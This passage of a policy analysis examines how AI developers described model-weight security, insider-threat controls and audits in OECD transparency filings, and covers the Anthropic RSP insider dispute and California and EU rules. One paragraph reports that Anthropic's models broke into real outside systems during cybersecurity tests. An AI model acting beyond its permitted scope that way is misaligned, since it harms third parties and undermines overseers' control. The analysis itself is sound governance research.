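- **Fujitsu** requires monitoring of suspicious behaviour and of privileged use, meaning the use of accounts with special powers. Administrators can often bypass ordinary access limits, so this is a sensible place to look. Fujitsu explicitly included AI systems.
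- **Preferred Networks** monitors system logs, permission settings and changes to those settings. This could reveal an employee who gives themselves access to a model.
- **Hitachi** filters data that staff send outside the company and keeps logs for later investigation. It also relies on a whistleblowing system and on employees watching one another.
- **Rakuten** uses a cloud access security broker, software that monitors how staff use cloud services, to catch misconduct and human error. It also has a whistleblowing hotline for all employees, including part-time and contract staff. The broker might miss copying from servers outside the cloud.

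These answers are more informative than a simple yes because readers can at least see what kind of theft each method might catch. NEC's and Fujitsu's methods look the most relevant to weights, since they could flag someone misusing legitimate access.

Neither KDDI nor ABEJA showed that it detects insider threats. KDDI wrote that it "detects threats through security monitoring", which could refer only to outside attackers. ABEJA cited internal regulations that prohibit insider threats, which give a company grounds to discipline an insider who steals but do not help it detect the theft.

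None of the nine mentioned requiring approval from several people for sensitive access, which RAND lists alongside an insider threat programme at SL3.

### The OECD's September 2025 analysis

Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the 20 reports available in September 2025, including seven of the nine above. Hitachi and ABEJA had not yet filed. In announcing the analysis, the OECD (2025) wrote that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The seven Japanese reports are weak evidence for this because the companies mostly described existing practices without giving start dates, so a reader cannot tell whether security had improved.

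The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the analysis, describes organisations as using several layers of protection, including secure test environments, gradual deployment and technical measures such as data filtering. It lists zero-trust architecture, penetration testing and real-time monitoring as "widely used" cybersecurity practices, and also mentions encryption.

The OECD's summary only partly matches what the seven companies wrote in Section 2 of their reports. Monitoring of some kind is common, but none of them mentioned zero trust there, only NEC mentioned penetration testing by name, and only Fujitsu and SoftBank mentioned encryption. These practices could still be widespread across the whole sample if enough of the other 13 reports mention them, and Google's does cite zero trust. The summary gives no counts, so "widely used" could mean most of the 20 or a handful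 of large companies.

The summary does not mention model weights, insider threats or how often organisations review their security. The security answers in the Japanese reports never mentioned weights either, so that omission is consistent with them. The omission of review frequency is more surprising, because the companies' answers were easiest to compare on that point.

The OECD acknowledged that comparisons between reports are sometimes limited, since the filers range from frontier developers to small teams working on RAG. It also reported that participants strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that this could penalise honesty. For example, NTT admitted that it had not yet decided on regular vulnerability checks. In a ranking, that answer would probably score worse than a vague assurance, even though it is more informative.

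## How specific were the answers, and could anyone check them?

Most written answers to question 2(g) are somewhat specific, in that they name at least one control. Few include details an outsider could check, and most of those details concern how companies handle reports of security flaws. None of the five largest developers said which attackers its model weight protections are meant to stop.

A claim counts as specific here if it states which control the company uses, what the control covers, how often the company applies it, or which attacker it should stop. A claim counts as checkable if an outsider could confirm or refute it from a public record, such as a certificate, an audit report or a published policy. One qualifying statement earns a whole answer the label, so the marking below is generous. Anthropic's column covers the two Transparency Hub sections the company cited for 2(g),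 in the version closest in date to its filing. Fujitsu and Rakuten are examples of companies outside the largest five that gave fuller answers.

| Part of 2(g) | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Microsoft | Fujitsu | Rakuten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (i) Cyber risk | Specific | Specific | Checkable | Checkable | Specific | Specific |
| (ii) Weights | Specific | Specific, but not about weights | Vague | Specific | Specific, but not about weights | No direct answer |
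| (iii) Vulnerabilities | Checkable | Checkable | Checkable | Checkable | Specific | Checkable |
| (iv) Frequency of review | Specific | Vague | Vague | Specific | Specific | Specific |
| (v) Insider threats | Specific | Barely specific | No answer | Specific | Specific | Specific |

The answers to part (iii) are the easiest to check, because a programme for reporting flaws only works if people outside the company can find it. OpenAI, for example, linked to its public disclosure policy and its public bounty page on Bugcrowd. These pages confirm that OpenAI accepts reports, but not that it fixes the flaws.

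Under part (i), Microsoft pointed to compliance documents for its Azure cloud service, and Anthropic wrote that it puts its assessors' documents on its Trust Center. KDDI's ISO/IEC 27001 certification is also fairly easy to check, though its scope is unclear.

None of the six gave a checkable answer on weights, frequency of review or insiders.

### Three claims and the evidence for them

OpenAI wrote that an independent third party audits its security measures at least once a year. A report or certificate could confirm this if it named the auditor, the date, the systems examined and the findings. OpenAI's answer gave none of these details. The filing linked to a Trust Portal under a question about privacy policies, but didn't connect it to the audit. The audit may be for SOC 2, and companies normally share full SOC 2 reports only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

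The most important detail about an audit is which systems it covered. An auditor could examine every system behind ChatGPT without looking at the research systems that hold unreleased weights. An outsider might therefore be able to confirm that some audit took place, but probably not that it covered those weights.

OpenAI also wrote that it reviews its controls "continuously", through red teaming, penetration testing, monitoring, audits and reassessments of whole programmes. Dated records of these reviews and the changes that followed would support the claim, but OpenAI supplied none. Even with such records, the claim would be hard to disprove, because almost any monitoring in a given week is consistent with it. Microsoft's "at least annually" sounds weaker but commits the company to more, because a single missed year would make it false.

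OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each reported having a dedicated insider threat team. Job advertisements and staff profiles, which are often public, could confirm that such a team exists. Microsoft named its team, so a reader knows what to search for.

To judge how well a team works, and not only that it exists, a reader would need to know what share of the people with access to weights it monitors, whether it covers contractors, and whether it catches employees who try to steal weights as a test. None of the three companies gave this information. Microsoft said its red teams always assume insider access, so it presumably has results that would be good evidence, but it did not publish them with its answer.

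The 2025 answers on secure testing mostly described keeping people out of test environments. According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, however, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and it then imposed security requirements on outside evaluators. These incidents were not thefts of weights.

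### Did anyone name an attacker?

None of the five largest developers gave a RAND security level in answer to 2(g) or said which attackers its controls should stop. The closest were Microsoft's count of the groups it tracks and the old reference to nation-states in Anthropic's hub. Neither shows which attackers the company expects to stop, because a company can study an attacker and conclude that its defenses would fail.

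Anthropic was more forthcoming elsewhere. In May 2025, a month after its filing, it published a report on the safeguards it calls ASL-3. There Anthropic wrote that its security measures protect weights against "non-state threat actors", and it named several of them:

- Limits on outgoing bandwidth, which make it slow and conspicuous to copy a very large file out of the network.
- Two-party authorisation for sensitive actions.
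- Control over which software can run on employees' devices.
- Formal procedures for making changes to systems.

This would have been a good answer to part (ii). Anthropic may not have finished the work by April, but it evidently did not consider this level of detail too dangerous to publish.

### What the Brookings study found

Bogen and colleagues found similar problems across all seven sections of the form. For their January 2026 Brookings study, they read 24 filings, collected 110 survey responses, and interviewed people who designed the framework or worked at AI companies and civil society groups.

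The filings ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Bogen and colleagues list Microsoft's at 60, OpenAI's at 30, Google's at 28 and Anthropic's at 10. Length is a poor guide to how much a filing contains about advanced AI. TELUS Digital's was the second longest, at 43 pages, but the company marked several sections not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

About a third of the filers linked extensively to outside material, some to add detail and others instead of answering. The researchers warned that a company's practices become hard to follow over time if the linked page changes. Anthropic's hub, one of the linked pages, has since changed. About a third of filings also referred back to their own earlier answers, as Google's did on vulnerability management.

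The filings were also hard to compare because they described different things. Thirteen organisations reported on company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one focused mainly on a model. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers. So two companies can both report "strict access controls" when one means staff accounts in general and the other means the servers that hold its weights.

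The study concluded that most answers "remained high-level and difficult to verify". Most organisations did not clearly separate measures they had in place from those they were planning or piloting. OpenAI's list of six published infrastructure measures, for example, does not make this distinction clear. Most organisations also rarely gave figures that would show whether a measure worked.

The researchers partly blamed questions of the form "Does your organization do X?", the wording the OECD used for part (v) on insiders. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, also attributed the wide variation between filings partly to the unstructured form. But wording can't explain all the differences, since Microsoft and Anthropic answered the same questions, and one wrote several paragraphs where the other wrote a sentence of references. Bogen and colleagues suggested that companies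 under heavy public scrutiny may give less detail in an open-ended form and direct readers to documents they manage themselves.

The survey is weaker evidence than the reading of the filings. Researchers were the largest group among respondents who gave an affiliation, and about half of all respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. The survey mostly measures awareness and general opinion, and provides little evidence about whether anyone had used the security answers to make a decision.

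### The dispute over Anthropic's security standard

An argument over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows what outsiders can do once a company has named the attackers it aims to stop. Under version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, models with certain dangerous capabilities had to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic wrote that it would evaluate whether its measures made it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it listed included criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with comparable resources.

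Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this commitment. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, reasoned as follows:

1. Anthropic's models run in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights are on machines there.
2. With a senior executive's backing, a corporate espionage team at one of these companies could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
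3. A competent team with that access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.
4. Corporate espionage teams are on Anthropic's list, so Anthropic has committed to stopping an attack that it probably cannot stop.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies has a capable team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6%. He objected that Anthropic's practice did not match its written policy, though he did not consider its choice especially reckless.

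Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. He added that he could not discuss specific partnerships.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, answered differently, saying that the scenario fell outside the policy. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic had amended a footnote to exclude all "sophisticated insiders" from the standard. The earlier version explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The policy defined sophisticated insiders as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. Karnofsky interpreted "insiders" to include people at a cloud provider with such access. He also doubted that executives would approve a theft from a partner.

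Habryka responded that almost everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would expand the excluded group from 50–100 people to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka pointed out that the footnote was about access to the systems that process the weights, which is a much looser condition.

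Habryka seems to have the better case on the wording. The policy's list referred to "internal employees", and few readers would guess that an Amazon executive could be an insider at Anthropic. Neither side proved its factual claims. Whether a cloud provider could extract the weights depends on arrangements that Anthropic won't discuss, and Habryka had inferred his account of the data centres from public information about where Anthropic's models are available.

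Still, the critic could make a definite accusation, and Anthropic had to explain what it had meant. Nobody could challenge OpenAI's statement that it enforces "strict access controls" in the same way, because OpenAI did not say whom the controls should stop. Companies also have a reason to stay vague, because specific claims are easier to challenge. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of Anthropic's policy, but also that the policy's level of detail was probably a mistake.

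Anthropic has since restructured the policy. It released version 3.0 in February, saying it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The current version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July. Its main sections cover recommendations for the industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, risk reports and governance, and the safety levels now appear in an appendix of notes.

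The roadmap is a public list of goals, some of them on security, that Anthropic calls "ambitious but achievable". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, one goal is to launch "moonshot" research projects aimed at unprecedented levels of security, and Anthropic accepts that missing its goals would "reflect poorly" on it. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic launches a project. But missing a goal is less serious than breaching a standard, and launching a project does not show which attackers the company can stop today.

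### The case for saying little

Companies have good reasons to withhold details, since these can help a thief and the OECD bars confidential information from the filings. When Clinton declined to give details, Habryka accepted the first reason and agreed not to press for them, though he remained sceptical.

This argument justifies some omissions better than others. A thief would gain little from knowing an auditor's name, the interval between reviews, or whether the insider programme covers contractors. The class of attacker a company can stop is a harder case, because a company that claims to stop only criminals admits that a state might succeed. But intelligence agencies probably assume this already, and Anthropic has said so publicly.

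Developers can give the remaining details to someone who has a duty to keep them secret. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by the US policy institute IAPS, proposes that developers write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The paper's insider threat indicators are meant mainly for confidential submission to regulators.

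Bogen and colleagues similarly recommended that filers state which parts of a submission had been externally audited, who audited them, when, and what the auditors found. That would give readers of OpenAI's filing most of what they need to judge its annual audit, without exposing how the controls work.

Anthropic already does a version of this for its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months and submits to independent reviewers. When a review is confidential, the public has to trust the reviewer and can't see whether they examined the right systems, but that is still better than having to trust the company alone.

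### What California and the EU require

Two newer sets of rules go further than the OECD's questionnaire. Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law does not prescribe particular controls or name a class of attacker, but developers must follow the framework they publish, and the state can seek penalties if they don't. They may redact details to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years.

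The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. Signatories agree to set a security goal that specifies which attackers they should stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing, and to put in place measures that meet it. For unreleased weights, the code lists encryption, restricted access and background checks on people who could reach them, though signatories may use alternatives that work equally well. Most of the detail goes to the European Commission's AI Office, not the public.

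California counts unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. But signatories to the EU code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, to the AI Office within days, even if no one is hurt.

CIO Dive reported that OpenAI has written a Frontier Governance Framework that responds to both sets of rules. The five largest filers all signed the EU code in 2025. By signing, they agreed to specify, at least to a regulator, the attackers that none of them named in answer to 2(g).
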